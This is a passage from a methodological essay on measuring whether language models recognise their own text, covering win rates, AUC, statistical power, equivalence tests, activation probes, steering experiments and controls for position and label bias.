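On XSUM, about 64% of GPT-3.5's consistent choices were right (26.9% of all pairs, against 14.9% wrong), even though its score of 0.535 was close to what guessing would give. On CNN/DailyMail, where it scored 0.481, only 39% of its consistent choices were right, so they favoured the wrong author. The paper does not give the number of pairs. If there were 1,000, GPT-3.5 would have been consistently right on 269 XSUM pairs and consistently wrong on 149, a much larger gap than guessing would normally produce.

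The 64% is not an estimate of how GPT-3.5 would do on all pairs without position bias. Consistent choices come from pairs in which the text had a strong enough effect to overcome the bias, and those pairs are probably easier than average. The last column allows for this by assuming that every pair has the same position bias and that the own text's advantage in log-odds varies along a normal curve. The own text wins in both orders when its advantage exceeds the bias, and loses in both when its disadvantage does. If $R$ and $W$ are the shares right and wrong in both orders, the estimated win rate is

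$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{z(R) - z(W)}{2}\right)$$

For GPT-3.5 on XSUM this gives about 58%. The estimate is rough because the bias probably differs between pairs, but it is more cautious than 64%.

On XSUM, Llama 2's consistent choices were almost evenly divided between its own texts and others, which fits an inability to recognise its own text. On CNN/DailyMail, it changed its choice every time the order of the texts was swapped. The method fails there because there were no consistent choices to count, and only the log-odds averaged over both orders could reveal a sign of recognition.

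### Mean confidence, accuracy and calibration error

None of the three figures that papers commonly report can replace a comparison of rankings. The mean confidence is 0.5 for all four invented evaluators. Separate means for own and other texts are more useful, but readers also need a measure of spread. Means of 0.503 and 0.497 give an AUC of 0.92 when each group has a standard deviation of 0.003, but only 0.52 when it is 0.1.

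Raw accuracy depends on the threshold as well as the ranking. Subtracting 0.1 from every log-odds value of the evaluator with a faint signal would lower its average confidence to about 0.478 for its own texts and 0.472 for others. It would then answer "no" to almost every text, and its accuracy would fall from 84% to 50%, while its AUC would stay at 0.92.

The uninformed evaluator has the lowest calibration error of the four, but the error depends on how researchers group the scores. The table above splits them at 0.5. With fifteen equal bins from 0 to 1, the middle bin would run from 0.467 to 0.533 and contain practically every score from the uninformed, faint-signal and reversed evaluators. For each of these evaluators, the average confidence in that bin would be 0.5 and half the texts would be the evaluator's own. All three would therefore have a calibration error of about zero, even though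 their AUCs are 0.50, 0.92 and 0.08.

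## Whether the test was large enough to find a signal

A win rate or AUC close to 0.5 may mean that the evaluator does not distinguish its own text from other text, or that the test was too small to show that it does. To tell which, readers need to know how much the result could have varied by chance. Panickssery and colleagues did not report this for their near-0.5 scores. NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published their paper, asks authors in a checklist about error bars and significance tests. Panickssery and colleagues answered "No" and explained that "it is unclear if commonly-used significance tests are directly applicable" to their scores. They promised to add a suitable test to the final version, but the published version still contains that promise and does not include a test.

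### Tests that apply to these scores

A valid test is possible because, if authorship makes no difference to the confidences, swapping the labels "own" and "other" on an article's two summaries is as likely to raise the score as to lower it. Their hesitation is still understandable, since a confidence averaged over two orders or divided by a sum is not a simple count of right answers.

The simplest option is a sign test on the paired win rate, leaving out ties. A permutation test also uses the sizes of the scores. The software swaps the labels on about half of the articles, chosen at random, so that a normalised score of 0.53 becomes 0.47. It then recalculates the average, and repeats the process perhaps 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of these averages at least as far from 0.5 as the observed average.

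The same idea works for AUC with unmatched texts. In the earlier example with three own texts and three others, the AUC was 0.83. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six texts to call "own", and six of them give an AUC at least that far from 0.5. The p-value is therefore 0.30, so the high AUC is only weak evidence that the model recognises its own text.

A bootstrap gives a range instead of a p-value. The software randomly draws articles with replacement until it has as many as the test contained, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the summaries of an article together, recalculates the statistic, and repeats the process many times. The middle 95% of the results give an approximate 95% interval. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average, whose standard error (its typical chance error) is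 the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of their number. The bootstrap is more useful for AUC, because each text takes part in many comparisons.

Miller's formula uses the standard deviation of the scores, which the published tables omit. GPT-3.5 had an average normalised score of 0.514 against Llama 2 on XSUM. If that average came from 500 articles whose scores had a standard deviation of 0.05, its standard error would be 0.002, and chance would be very unlikely to explain the difference from 0.5. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error would be 0.009, and chance could easily explain the difference.

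### How many texts a test needs

For an evaluator that does not discriminate, the standard error of AUC has a simple form. With $m$ own texts, $n$ other texts and no tied scores,

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{m+n+1}{12\,mn}}$$

The 95% range is 1.96 standard errors on either side of 0.5. It is ±0.08 with 100 texts of each kind and ±0.036 with 500 of each. For a collection like those of Bai and colleagues, with 100 of the model's own texts and 900 by others, it is ±0.06. Adding more texts by others would barely narrow the range, because with only 100 of the model's own texts it can't fall below about ±0.057.

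Researchers can also work out in advance how large a test they need. Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size. The table gives the number of independent pairs needed for 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level.

| True win rate | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 47 |
| 0.60 | 194 |
| 0.55 | about 780 |
| 0.52 | about 4,900 |
| 0.51 | about 19,600 |

Halving the distance between the true win rate and 0.5 roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed to detect it. The 50 WikiHow articles that St. Amand and colleagues used would be enough to detect a win rate of 0.70 between two particular models, but not one of 0.60. With 8,192 pairs, the number of news articles in *LLM Self-Recognition*, a test could detect a true win rate of about 0.515.

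How large the test must be also depends on what researchers record. Miller recommends using token probabilities instead of sampled answers where possible, because sampling adds random variation. In his example, where the probabilities of a correct answer are spread evenly from 0 to 1, using token probabilities cuts the variance of the average score by two-thirds.

The gain from recording confidences instead of sampled yes/no answers is much larger when all the confidences are near 0.5. For the invented evaluator with a faint signal and an AUC of 0.92, nine random pairs of confidences would give more than 80% power. With only sampled yes/no answers, which are right 50.3% of the time, a researcher would need about 218,000 texts to reach 80% power.

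### The p-values for Llama 3 8B

Ackerman and Panickssery reported p-values for their individual test, which suggest that the test was smaller than it appears. The methods section lists 1,000 texts for three of the datasets and 1,188 for DOLLY. On DOLLY, the chat model's win rate was 52.3%, with a p-value of 0.3576. That p-value corresponds to 0.92 standard errors from 50% in a two-sided normal test, so one standard error was 2.5 percentage points, the value expected for 400 pairs.

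Six of the eight p-values are consistent with 400 pairs. The other two are given as 0.0001, but 400 pairs would produce smaller values, so 0.0001 is probably the lowest figure the researchers printed. The appendix does not give the number of pairs either. Its p-values for the tests without articles or instructions imply different numbers, such as about 157 pairs for CNN/DailyMail and 604 for DOLLY.

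If the test used 400 pairs, the 95% interval for the DOLLY result runs from about 47% to 57%. That range includes both chance and the 57.2% win rate that the same model achieved on CNN/DailyMail, which the researchers counted as a success. A test with 400 pairs would detect a true win rate of 55% only about half the time. Even with all 1,188 pairs, the p-value would be about 0.11 and the interval about 49% to 55%. So the DOLLY result doesn't show that the model failed to recognise its summaries of Wikipedia articles.

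### Evidence that there is no signal

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which concerns whether a compressed model performs as well as the original, notes that a small enough evaluation cannot detect any difference. To support a claim of no difference, researchers need an equivalence test. They choose a margin beforehand, such as win rates from 0.45 to 0.55, then test separately whether the data exclude a win rate of 0.55 or more and whether they exclude one of 0.45 or less. If the data exclude both at the 5% level, the evaluator is practically at chance. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin, as *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) does.

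Three rows of the table below use results for Llama 3 8B, assuming 400 pairs each, and the row with 10,000 pairs is invented.

| Win rate | Pairs | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion with a margin of 45% to 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57.2% (chat model, CNN/DailyMail) | 400 | 52.4–62.0% | 53.1–61.3% | Better than chance |
| 52.3% (chat model, DOLLY) | 400 | 47.4–57.2% | 48.2–56.4% | Undecided |
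| 50.0% (base model, CNN/DailyMail) | 400 | 45.1–54.9% | 45.9–54.1% | Practically at chance |
| 51.5% (invented) | 10,000 | 50.5–52.5% | 50.7–52.3% | Above chance, but by a negligible amount |

The base model would also pass on XSUM and DOLLY, but not on SAD, where its 90% interval starts at 44.4%. This is stronger evidence that the base model cannot tell its own texts from human ones than a string of high p-values would be. It is still only an illustration, because Ackerman and Panickssery did not set a margin before they saw the results.

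The invented row shows why a very large test also needs a margin. *NOLLI* (2026), which tested models on puzzles in English and Korean, reports real cases. Four models had statistically detectable differences between the languages, but none exceeded 4.8 percentage points, well inside the study's margin of 10.

An evaluator passes if the 90% interval around its measured win rate falls entirely between 0.45 and 0.55. If its true win rate is exactly 0.5, it needs about 860 pairs to have an 80% chance of passing. With 270 pairs or fewer, the interval around a result of 0.5 is wider than the allowed range, so even that result would fail. Narrowing the range to between 0.48 and 0.52 raises the number of pairs needed for the same 80% chance to about 5,350.

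The margin should depend on how the evaluator could use a small ability to recognise its own text. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) justified a margin of 5 percentage points by comparing it with gaps of 30 to 48 points between stronger and weaker models, and also reported results for margins of 3 and 7. In self-recognition, a win rate of 0.55 hardly matters to a judge that sees one pair of summaries. But a model that saw 100 independent pairs from the same two authors, and went with the majority of its judgments, would correctly identify which author was itself about 84% of the time. A margin that suits judgments of single pairs would therefore be too wide when the model can combine many.

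*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) applied an equivalence test to a related question, whether eight open models could report that someone had altered their internal computations. Across 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered runs, the AUC was 0.5007, and Ferrara bounds the effect below 0.15 percentage points. A version of one model trained to report such changes had an AUC of about 1.0, so the procedure could detect the ability when it was present.

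The bound is tighter than the standard error formula would suggest. For that many runs, the formula would give a 95% range of about ±0.76 points if the scores varied freely and had no ties. The bound is probably tighter because many of the models' answers were identical in both conditions, and identical answers always produce ties. One model gave the same yes/no answer on every scorable trial, so its answers had an AUC of exactly 0.5, but its stated confidence in them had an AUC of 0.647. An equivalence result therefore applies only to the quantity tested, and a tight bound on yes/no answers doesn't rule out a signal in the stated confidence.

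### Texts that share a source

All these sample sizes assume independent pairs. Summaries of the same article, or essays written from the same prompt, are not independent if some articles or prompts make an author easier to recognise. Miller compared ordinary standard errors with clustered ones, which allow for related questions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered error was 3.05 times as large, so the result was about as precise as one from a ninth as many independent questions.

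If each article supplies $k$ pairs whose results have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average grows by a factor of $1 + (k-1)\rho$. Panickssery and colleagues paired each evaluator's summary of an article with summaries from three other authors, so in the worst case, $\rho = 1$, three pairs give only as much information as one. With 1,000 pairs, GPT-3.5's excess of right over wrong consistent choices on XSUM would be 5.9 standard errors if the pairs were independent, and 3.4 in the worst case. On CNN/DailyMail, where GPT-3.5 favoured the wrong author, the excess of wrong choices would fall from 4.2 standard errors to 2.4. The XSUM result would still be very strong evidence, but the CNN/DailyMail result would be less secure.

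The remedy is to resample or count whole sources. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, asks each of 30 questions in six paraphrases and resamples the 30 questions rather than the 180 prompts. The two orders of the same pair should also be kept together, though Ackerman and Panickssery counted them separately in their pairwise test. When several language models judge the same texts, mixed-effects models are an alternative. These assume one common amount of variation between sources, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) suggests checking whether that is reasonable by comparing their results with those from clustered errors.

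### Many models and datasets

A study that tests many models is likely to find some apparent signals by luck. Bai and colleagues tested ten models on two collections, which gives 20 comparisons. If no model could recognise its own text and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would be significant at the 5% level. With 24 evaluators in four domains, about five of the 96 results would be significant by chance on average.

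Holm's procedure corrects for this by holding the smallest p-values to stricter thresholds. With $k$ tests, the smallest must be below $0.05/k$, the next below $0.05/(k-1)$, and so on until one fails. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, applies it to every comparison. The library also offers the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which is less strict because it limits the expected share of false findings among the significant results.

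The three significant results in Ackerman and Panickssery's main individual test all survive Holm's correction for eight tests. The significance of the 40.6% win rate on XSUM without the articles is less certain. Its p-value of 0.0068 passes Holm's correction if only the five tests without context are counted. If the eight main tests are included too, the threshold is 0.00625 and the result narrowly fails, though it still passes the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. The evidence that the model scored its own short summaries below human ones is therefore weaker than the p-value alone suggests. Researchers should decide which tests to group together before they see the results.

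### Noise in the confidences themselves

A model can give slightly different probabilities for the same prompt, even at temperature 0. Computers round numbers, so adding them in a different order can change the total, and the order depends partly on which other prompts the processor is handling at the same time. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, tested four models while varying the other prompts in the batch. Token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied significantly from run to run, while those close to 0 or 1 varied much less. Scores near 0.5 are in the range where this noise is largest.

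Random noise makes a signal harder to detect, but it doesn't create one. For the evaluator with a faint signal, extra noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 would lower the AUC from 0.92 to about 0.66. Averaging several runs reduces this noise, as long as the surrounding prompts change between runs.

Rounding can also hide a faint signal. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compares three number formats, including BF16, a common 16-bit format, and FP32, a more precise 32-bit one. Before calculating probabilities, a model gives every token a raw score called a logit. Between 16 and 32, BF16 can represent only multiples of 0.125. If both answer tokens have logits in that range and the software stores them in BF16, the next possible confidence above 0.500 is 0.531. The small difference between average confidences of 0.503 and 0.497 would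 disappear into ties or depend on which way the logits happened to round. Someone who sees many confidences at exactly 0.5 should therefore check the number format before concluding that the model cannot recognise its own text, and repeat the test in FP32 if possible.

Numerical differences can also create a false signal if they correlate with authorship. If the software scores all the model's own texts in one batch and all the others in another, or on different hardware, the scores may shift slightly between batches. When every confidence score is within 0.01 of 0.5, such a shift may make it look as if the model can tell the texts apart. Mixing the two kinds of text at random in every batch prevents this.

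## Whether the model holds a signal its answer does not use

A large enough test can show that an evaluator's answers carry no information about who wrote a text, but it can't show why. The texts may be too alike for anyone to tell apart. They may differ in ways that nothing inside the model registers. Or the model may register the difference but not use it in its answer. Researchers can find out whether the texts differ by testing whether a separate program can tell them apart. To find out whether the model registers the difference, they have to examine its internal calculations. To find out whether it can report the difference, they have to look at its answers, possibly after giving it a better prompt or further training.

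### Outside classifiers

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to tell which model wrote a text. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) trained several on C programs by five models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3. The best were right about 95% of the time, where guessing would give about 20%. Comments in the code were the most useful clue, but one classifier was still right 85% of the time without them, down from 93%.

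News summaries leave a writer less freedom because the article determines most of the content. The closest comparison is *Beyond Via* (2026), in which models polished existing academic abstracts. A classifier could tell two models' versions apart 80% to 90% of the time, and it picked the correct model out of four about 60% of the time.

Accuracy falls when the texts differ from the training examples. *Authorship Attribution in Multilingual Machine-Generated Texts* (2025) found that classifiers did worse in languages they had not trained on and more often confused models with similar architectures. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that learns how each family of models writes, then picks the family most likely to have produced the text. When both the type of text and the model version were new, the method was right 74% of the time, nine percentage points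 better than the strongest alternative.

So a lack of distinguishing features in the texts is a poor general explanation for scores near 0.5. A particular set of texts could still lack them, which can be checked by training a classifier on some of those texts and testing it on others from different articles. But even a perfect classifier would be little evidence of what the evaluator can detect, because the evaluator gets no labelled examples in an ordinary self-recognition test.

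### Perplexity

A language model has one obvious clue to its own writing, which is how predictable it finds the text. For a text of $T$ tokens, perplexity is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Models tend to write tokens they consider probable, so their own texts should usually have low perplexity.

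Ackerman and Panickssery checked whether the chat version of Llama 3 8B used this clue in the pairwise test. They compared the perplexity of the model's own text with that of the matching human text, then correlated the ratio with its answers.

| Dataset | Own perplexity divided by human perplexity (median) | Pairs in which the own text was less perplexing | Correlation with answers |
|---|---|---|---|
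| CNN/DailyMail | 0.53 | 80% | 0.04 |
| XSUM | 0.91 | 54% | −0.01 |
| DOLLY | 0.74 | 64% | 0.06 |
| SAD | 0.11 | 99% | −0.04 |

If the model had claimed the less perplexing text as its own, the correlations would be clearly negative, but they are all close to zero. The largest in the whole study, which also covered texts by other models, was positive, at 0.16, and accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the answers.

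Always choosing the text with lower perplexity would have given the right answer on 99% of the SAD pairs, while the model's win rate in the individual test on that dataset was 65.8%. This rule would also have helped against GPT-4, whose summaries had higher perplexity for Llama in 65% of CNN/DailyMail pairs and 77% of XSUM pairs. But on XSUM's human summaries it would have scored only 54%, below the model's 61.0%, so the model must have responded to something other than perplexity there.

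A model calculates token probabilities to predict the next token, and its training may not have taught it to use them when someone asks who wrote a text. Perplexity is also only half of the evidence, because the likelihood ratio depends on how probable the text would be from another author too, and a routine sentence, for example, has low perplexity whoever wrote it.

### A classifier for the model's activations

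Each layer of a language model turns every token the model reads into a long list of numbers, called activations. *LLM Self-Recognition* tested whether these numbers distinguish a model's own text from human text. Four small models wrote summaries of one or two sentences for 8,192 BBC articles, and each model then read its own summaries and the BBC's. The researchers averaged the activations over all tokens at one layer, usually near the middle of the model. They trained a linear classifier, which multiplies each averaged number by a weight and adds up the results, on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest.

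The table gives AUC in percent, with perplexity as the baseline. The model read each summary either after the original prompt, which included the article, or on its own.

| Model | Activations, summary alone | Activations, with prompt | Perplexity, summary alone | Perplexity, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 98.58 | 99.82 | 52.27 | 97.07 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 99.03 | 99.96 | 47.49 | 99.43 |
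| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.16 | 99.99 | 47.86 | 99.19 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 99.99 | 100 | 32.33 | 99.71 |

Without the prompt, perplexity was almost useless for the Llama models and misleading for Ministral, which usually assigned lower perplexity to the human summaries than to its own. The researchers suggest that Ministral may have seen some of the BBC texts in training. A model in that position that used perplexity to identify its own text would tend to fail to recognise it.

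The classifiers used more than length to tell the summaries apart. Ministral's summaries averaged 44 tokens and the human ones 26, so length alone would give an AUC of about 92% if lengths were normally distributed. But Llama 3.2 1B's summaries averaged 27 tokens, for which the same calculation gives only about 55%, and its classifier still reached 98.58%. When the researchers removed capitals and punctuation and kept only the 10% of pairs closest in length, accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point.

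These results are impressive, but "self-recognition" overstates them. Each classifier learned to separate one model's summaries from human ones, and its training data included no other model's summaries. When the researchers replaced Llama 3.1 8B's summaries with Ministral's, the classifier trained on Llama's activations was right 98.7% of the time, slightly more than the 98.0% it scored on Llama's own. It had evidently learned what machine-written summaries look like. The classifier trained on Ministral's activations was more selective, and its accuracy fell to between 77% and 81% on the Llama models' summaries. Some of that drop may come from the greater length of Ministral's summaries.

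It is also unclear how much the models' own processing contributed. Activations encode the text, so a classifier can find in them whatever it could have found in the words. In this study, even the weakest layer gave an AUC of about 97% or more. That was usually the first layer, where the model has done very little processing of the text.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) shows how misleading a classifier's score can be. Classifiers trained on models' activations seemed to predict whether the models' written conclusions were correct, with an AUC of 0.856, but ten simple features of the visible answers, such as length and format, gave 0.870. With more careful labels, the simple features beat the classifiers by 12 to 13 points for one of the models.

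*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), a study of a different kind of self-report, included the comparison that is missing here. Researchers altered models' activations to induce states such as "pain" or "sadness", which the models generally did not report. A classifier using the activations just before the report distinguished pain from sadness with a balanced accuracy of at least 98%. The same procedure reached 58% to 77% using only the text of the transcripts, so the activations held information that the text did not.

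Self-recognition can't produce quite the same contrast, because the model has only the text to judge from. Comparison with a text-only classifier would still show whether the model's processing of the text makes authorship easier to detect. It would also help to take the activations from the last token before the answer, after the model has read the question. *LLM Self-Recognition* averaged activations over the text and never asked the models who wrote it, so it can't show that the same models would have answered wrongly.

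### The authorship direction in Llama 3 8B

Ackerman and Panickssery looked at the activations of Llama 3 8B's chat version as it answered the question. They began with 734 pairs of texts, each containing one text by the model and one by a human, that the model had judged correctly and with high confidence in the individual test. They asked about each text again with a choice between "A" and "B", and varied the wording and which letter meant "me". The model answered correctly about 68% of the time, and it judged both texts correctly in 290 pairs.

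For those pairs, the researchers subtracted the average activations for human texts from the average for the model's own. The result is a direction, a pattern of changes across the thousands of numbers in a layer, that separates the model's texts from human ones. This direction might also have reflected the letters or pronouns in the answer. To remove their influence, the researchers calculated a second direction from simple prompts that made the model say "A" or "B", "Yes" or "No", or words such as "I" and "she". They then subtracted from the first direction whatever it had in common with the second.

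Adding the direction to the activations at layers 14 to 16, about halfway through the model, made the model claim to have written every text, including those by humans, and subtracting it made the model deny writing any of them, including its own. In open conversation, when asked who had written a news report about election lawsuits, the model normally suggested a journalist, but with the direction added it replied, "I think that I wrote this!" Adding the direction at layer 16 had no effect on an unrelated yes/no task about names, so it did not simply make the model agree.

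Steering of this kind proves that the direction can control the answer, but not that the answer depends on the direction when the model runs without steering.

Removing the direction is a better test, because nothing should change if the model wasn't using it. Without it, the model claimed to have written under 30% of the texts, down from about 50%, and the claims fell regardless of who had written the text. In signal detection terms, that looks more like a shift in the threshold than a loss of discrimination. The model seems to use the direction to say "mine" rather than to work out which texts are its own.

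There is weak evidence that the direction also carries information about authorship. The model's own texts activated it slightly more than human texts did, and the model was more likely to claim texts that activated it more, though the correlation was only about 0.11 for its own texts on SAD. When the researchers removed the direction from the tokens of the text but not from the answer token, the probability of the right answer fell in 55.6% of SAD trials and 58.1% of trials with answers from the website Quora. It should have fallen in about half if the direction carried nothing useful.

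The base model comes closest to having a signal that its answers do not use. Its activations along this direction also differed between the two groups of texts, but they had no such correlation with its answers, which were at chance. Ackerman and Panickssery think the chat model learned in post-training to base its answers on this difference. It is less clear what the difference consists of. The texts that activated the direction most were cheerful and conversational, and those at the other end were unpleasant or technical. The model may be detecting that a text sounds like an assistant and taking that as a sign that it wrote the text.

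### Models that can report the difference

Some recent models can identify the source of a text without special training. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies. They prompted the model to list the features that pointed to a particular author, with quotations, and then name a developer. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each named the right company for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For the other eight companies, they were right at most 35% of the time.

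A preference for famous names probably contributed to the gap between 98% and 35%, but it can't explain the 98%, because a model that picked at random among the three famous companies would be right about a third of the time. By contrast, the ten models tested by Bai and colleagues did barely better than chance at naming the author. It isn't clear what made the difference, since the models, texts and prompt have all changed and a company is easier to name than an exact model. Even if Claude recognises Anthropic's style and names the company, it could still answer "no" to "Did you write this?"

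Some older models also did better than chance without extra training, including GPT-4 and the chat version of Llama 3 8B. But GPT-3.5's individual scores on CNN/DailyMail were close to 0.5 until Panickssery and colleagues trained it on pairs of summaries from that collection. The table gives its normalised scores against each of the other authors, after training on its own summaries and on unrelated tasks.

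| Training | Against GPT-4 | Against Llama 2 | Against humans | Against Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.493 | 0.502 | 0.518 | 0.498 |
| Own summaries, 10 examples | 0.490 | 0.495 | 0.525 | 0.498 |
| Own summaries, 500 articles | 0.721 | 0.723 | 0.888 | 0.806 |
| Always answer "1" | 0.497 | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.502 |
| Count vowels | 0.497 | 0.499 | 0.544 | 0.508 |
| Pick the longer summary | 0.505 | 0.519 | 0.544 | 0.517 |

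The test used a different format from the training, so GPT-3.5 can't have improved just by learning which answer to give. A change in response bias can't explain its improvement at telling its own summaries from GPT-4's either. Before training, its average raw confidence was slightly higher for GPT-4's summaries than for its own, so a lower threshold could not have revealed a gap in favour of its own.

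The controls are less reassuring on XSUM. Training on CNN/DailyMail summaries raised the score against humans from 0.581 to 0.892, but training to count vowels in CNN/DailyMail summaries also raised it, to 0.742. Practice at comparing summaries may have helped by itself. Vowel training may also have made GPT-3.5 less inclined to say yes, which would raise the normalised score even if the model got no better at telling the summaries apart.

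Llama 2 showed no comparable gain in the individual test, but its choices in the pairwise test changed. After training on XSUM, it chose its own summary in both orders on 65.4% of XSUM pairs, up from 8.7%, and the other summary on 8.4%, up from 8.1%. Its average confidence in the pairwise test fell to 0.454, which is hard to reconcile with those choices. Its individual scores on the same collection stayed between 0.483 and 0.514. If the counts are right, Llama 2 had learned to pick out its own summaries, but its yes/no answers did not reflect this.

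### Whether training creates the ability

One objection is that training may have given GPT-3.5 an ability to recognise its own summaries that it did not have before. Any capable program could learn any author's style from labelled examples. The same objection applies to a classifier trained on activations, since it learns from labels that the model never had.

Success in a new format doesn't settle whether the model had the signal before training. St. Amand and colleagues trained some models to claim another model's text as their own, and the false claim also carried over to formats and topics outside the training. A useful control would therefore be to train two copies of a model on the same number of examples, one to claim its own text and the other to claim another model's. If the first copy learns no faster than the second, there is little reason to think that training revealed an existing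 signal. For a fair comparison, the two models' styles would have to be about equally easy to tell from the alternatives.

A model can learn what the question means from a few training examples, but it can hardly learn a style from them. In the pairwise test on XSUM, two examples raised GPT-3.5's win rate from about 58% to 65%, by the estimate used earlier to allow for position bias, which suggests that some ability was already present. On CNN/DailyMail, the estimate after two examples was 50% or 38%, depending on which collection the examples came from, and even ten examples left the individual scores unchanged. The large gain after 500 articles looks more like learning. These are single training runs without error bars, so the contrast is only suggestive.

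For classifiers that read activations, several controls would help:

- A classifier that sees only the words shows how much of the result needs the model at all.
- Activations from a different model reading the same texts show whether the author has any advantage as a reader.
- Texts by other models, in training as well as testing, force the classifier to separate "mine" from "machine-written".

The result from Desai and colleagues largely avoids the objection, because their models received no labelled examples or writing samples. But during their original training, those models may well have read many texts labelled as the work of ChatGPT or Claude. They could have learned a famous model's style from those texts, as an outside classifier would, and a model could know its own style only from such labelled texts.

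## How to calibrate the measurement

Calibrating a self-recognition test differs from calibrating a model's confidence. A calibrated test gives a score of 0.5 when there is no self-recognition to detect, and a higher score when there is. A model's confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the model is right. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) makes the same distinction for language models in general, and compares calibrating a test to zeroing a weighing scale. If every score is off by the same amount, the scores are still in the right order and subtracting that amount corrects them all. Subtraction doesn't help if the score stays the same whatever text is tested, so the procedure below checks that the score changes before correcting it.

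### Designing the test

The evaluating model should have written half the texts, and the prompt should state that proportion, so that 0.5 is the right answer when the model has no evidence about who wrote a text. Each of the model's texts should be paired with one that someone else wrote from the same source. Choosing pairs of similar length is better than cutting the longer text, because an unfinished sentence can reveal which text was cut.

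A simple classifier can check whether the matching worked. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) ran a similar check for models that choose from a list of options. They had considered building each list from the right answer and its closest alternatives. But a classifier given only the list, not the message it belonged to, could pick out the right answer 97.6% of the time on one dataset and 90.2% on another, where guessing would give 5%. They switched to fixed lists. In a self-recognition test, the equivalent is a classifier given only length, punctuation and layout. If it can tell the model's own texts from others, the evaluator may be using the same clues.

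The choice of answer words can also affect which answer a model gives. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, showed five small models some labelled sentences and asked them to label more. They tested ten pairs of labels, changing only the words that stood for positive and negative. After eight examples, Llama 3 8B chose the positive label for 59% of sentences when the labels were "strong" and "weak", and for 99% when they were "kind" and "cruel", although only half the sentences were positive.

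Models can also be biased towards "Yes" or "No". In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) found a moderate lean towards "No" in 12 open models, while two of Guo and Yuan's five models answered "yes" almost every time. Researchers can't assume the direction of the bias, so they should present each text twice, swapping which answer means "mine".

In a pairwise test, the order of the texts also has to change. The digit "1" normally goes with the first text, so swapping the texts alone can't show whether the evaluator prefers the digit or the position. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, separated label bias from position bias in multiple-choice questions. The bias barely changed when they shuffled the letters so that "A" could label any position, but it usually fell a lot when they removed the letters, so most of it was towards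 particular letters. A self-recognition test could number the first text "2" half the time. Combined with swapping the texts, this gives four versions of every pair. The unusual numbering may reduce accuracy, since GPT-3.5's accuracy on one benchmark fell from 67.2% to 63.9% when the letters were out of order.

The evaluator should also answer the opposite question, "Did someone else write this?", to measure any preference for the word "No". Suppose the evaluator gives "Yes" a probability of 0.10 for "Did you write this?" and 0.60 for the opposite question. The log-odds of "Yes" are −2.20 and 0.41. Half their sum, −0.90, measures the preference for "No". Half their difference (the first minus the second), −1.30, removes that preference and gives a corrected confidence of 0.21, instead of 0.10, that the evaluator wrote the text.

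Asking the opposite question as well can't remove the effect of a reluctance to claim authorship. A reluctant evaluator would say "no" when asked whether it wrote the text and "yes" when asked whether somebody else did, and an evaluator with evidence that somebody else wrote the text would give the same answers. The fitted intercept described below corrects for this reluctance.

Finally, all the texts should appear in the same part of the conversation. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that chat models are more confident in an answer presented as their own earlier output than in the same answer presented as a user's. Presenting every text as the evaluator's last reply could therefore raise all the scores. St. Amand and colleagues found that median accuracy was lower with that layout than when the texts were in the user's message.

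### Controls with a known result

Controls show what scores the test produces when the researchers already know the answer. Panickssery and colleagues trained models to respond either with a constant answer or at random, but a few lines of code can do the same.

The constant answerer gives every text the same confidence. Its AUC should be exactly 0.5, and its score on any other measure shows what a model can score on that measure without any ability to recognise its own text. For example, always answering "no" gets 90% accuracy on the collections of Bai and colleagues.

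A random answerer draws its confidence scores for the model's own texts and for other texts from the same distribution, which should resemble that of the model's real scores. Running it a thousand times shows how far from 0.5 the result can land by chance.

For the third control, researchers keep the evaluator's real scores, shuffle the labels "own" and "other" within each source, and rerun the whole analysis, including any recalibration. This can expose mistakes in the analysis. For example, if the software reverses the answers whenever the AUC falls below 0.5, shuffled labels for 100 texts of each kind will give an average AUC of about 0.53 instead of 0.50.

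The test also needs a comparison that the evaluator ought to pass. The simplest is to state above each text whether the evaluator or someone else wrote it. If the evaluator still scores its own texts no higher than the others, either it has not understood the question or the software is reading the wrong tokens. Wording the label as "you wrote this" avoids relying on a model's name, which GPT-5 sometimes failed to recognise.

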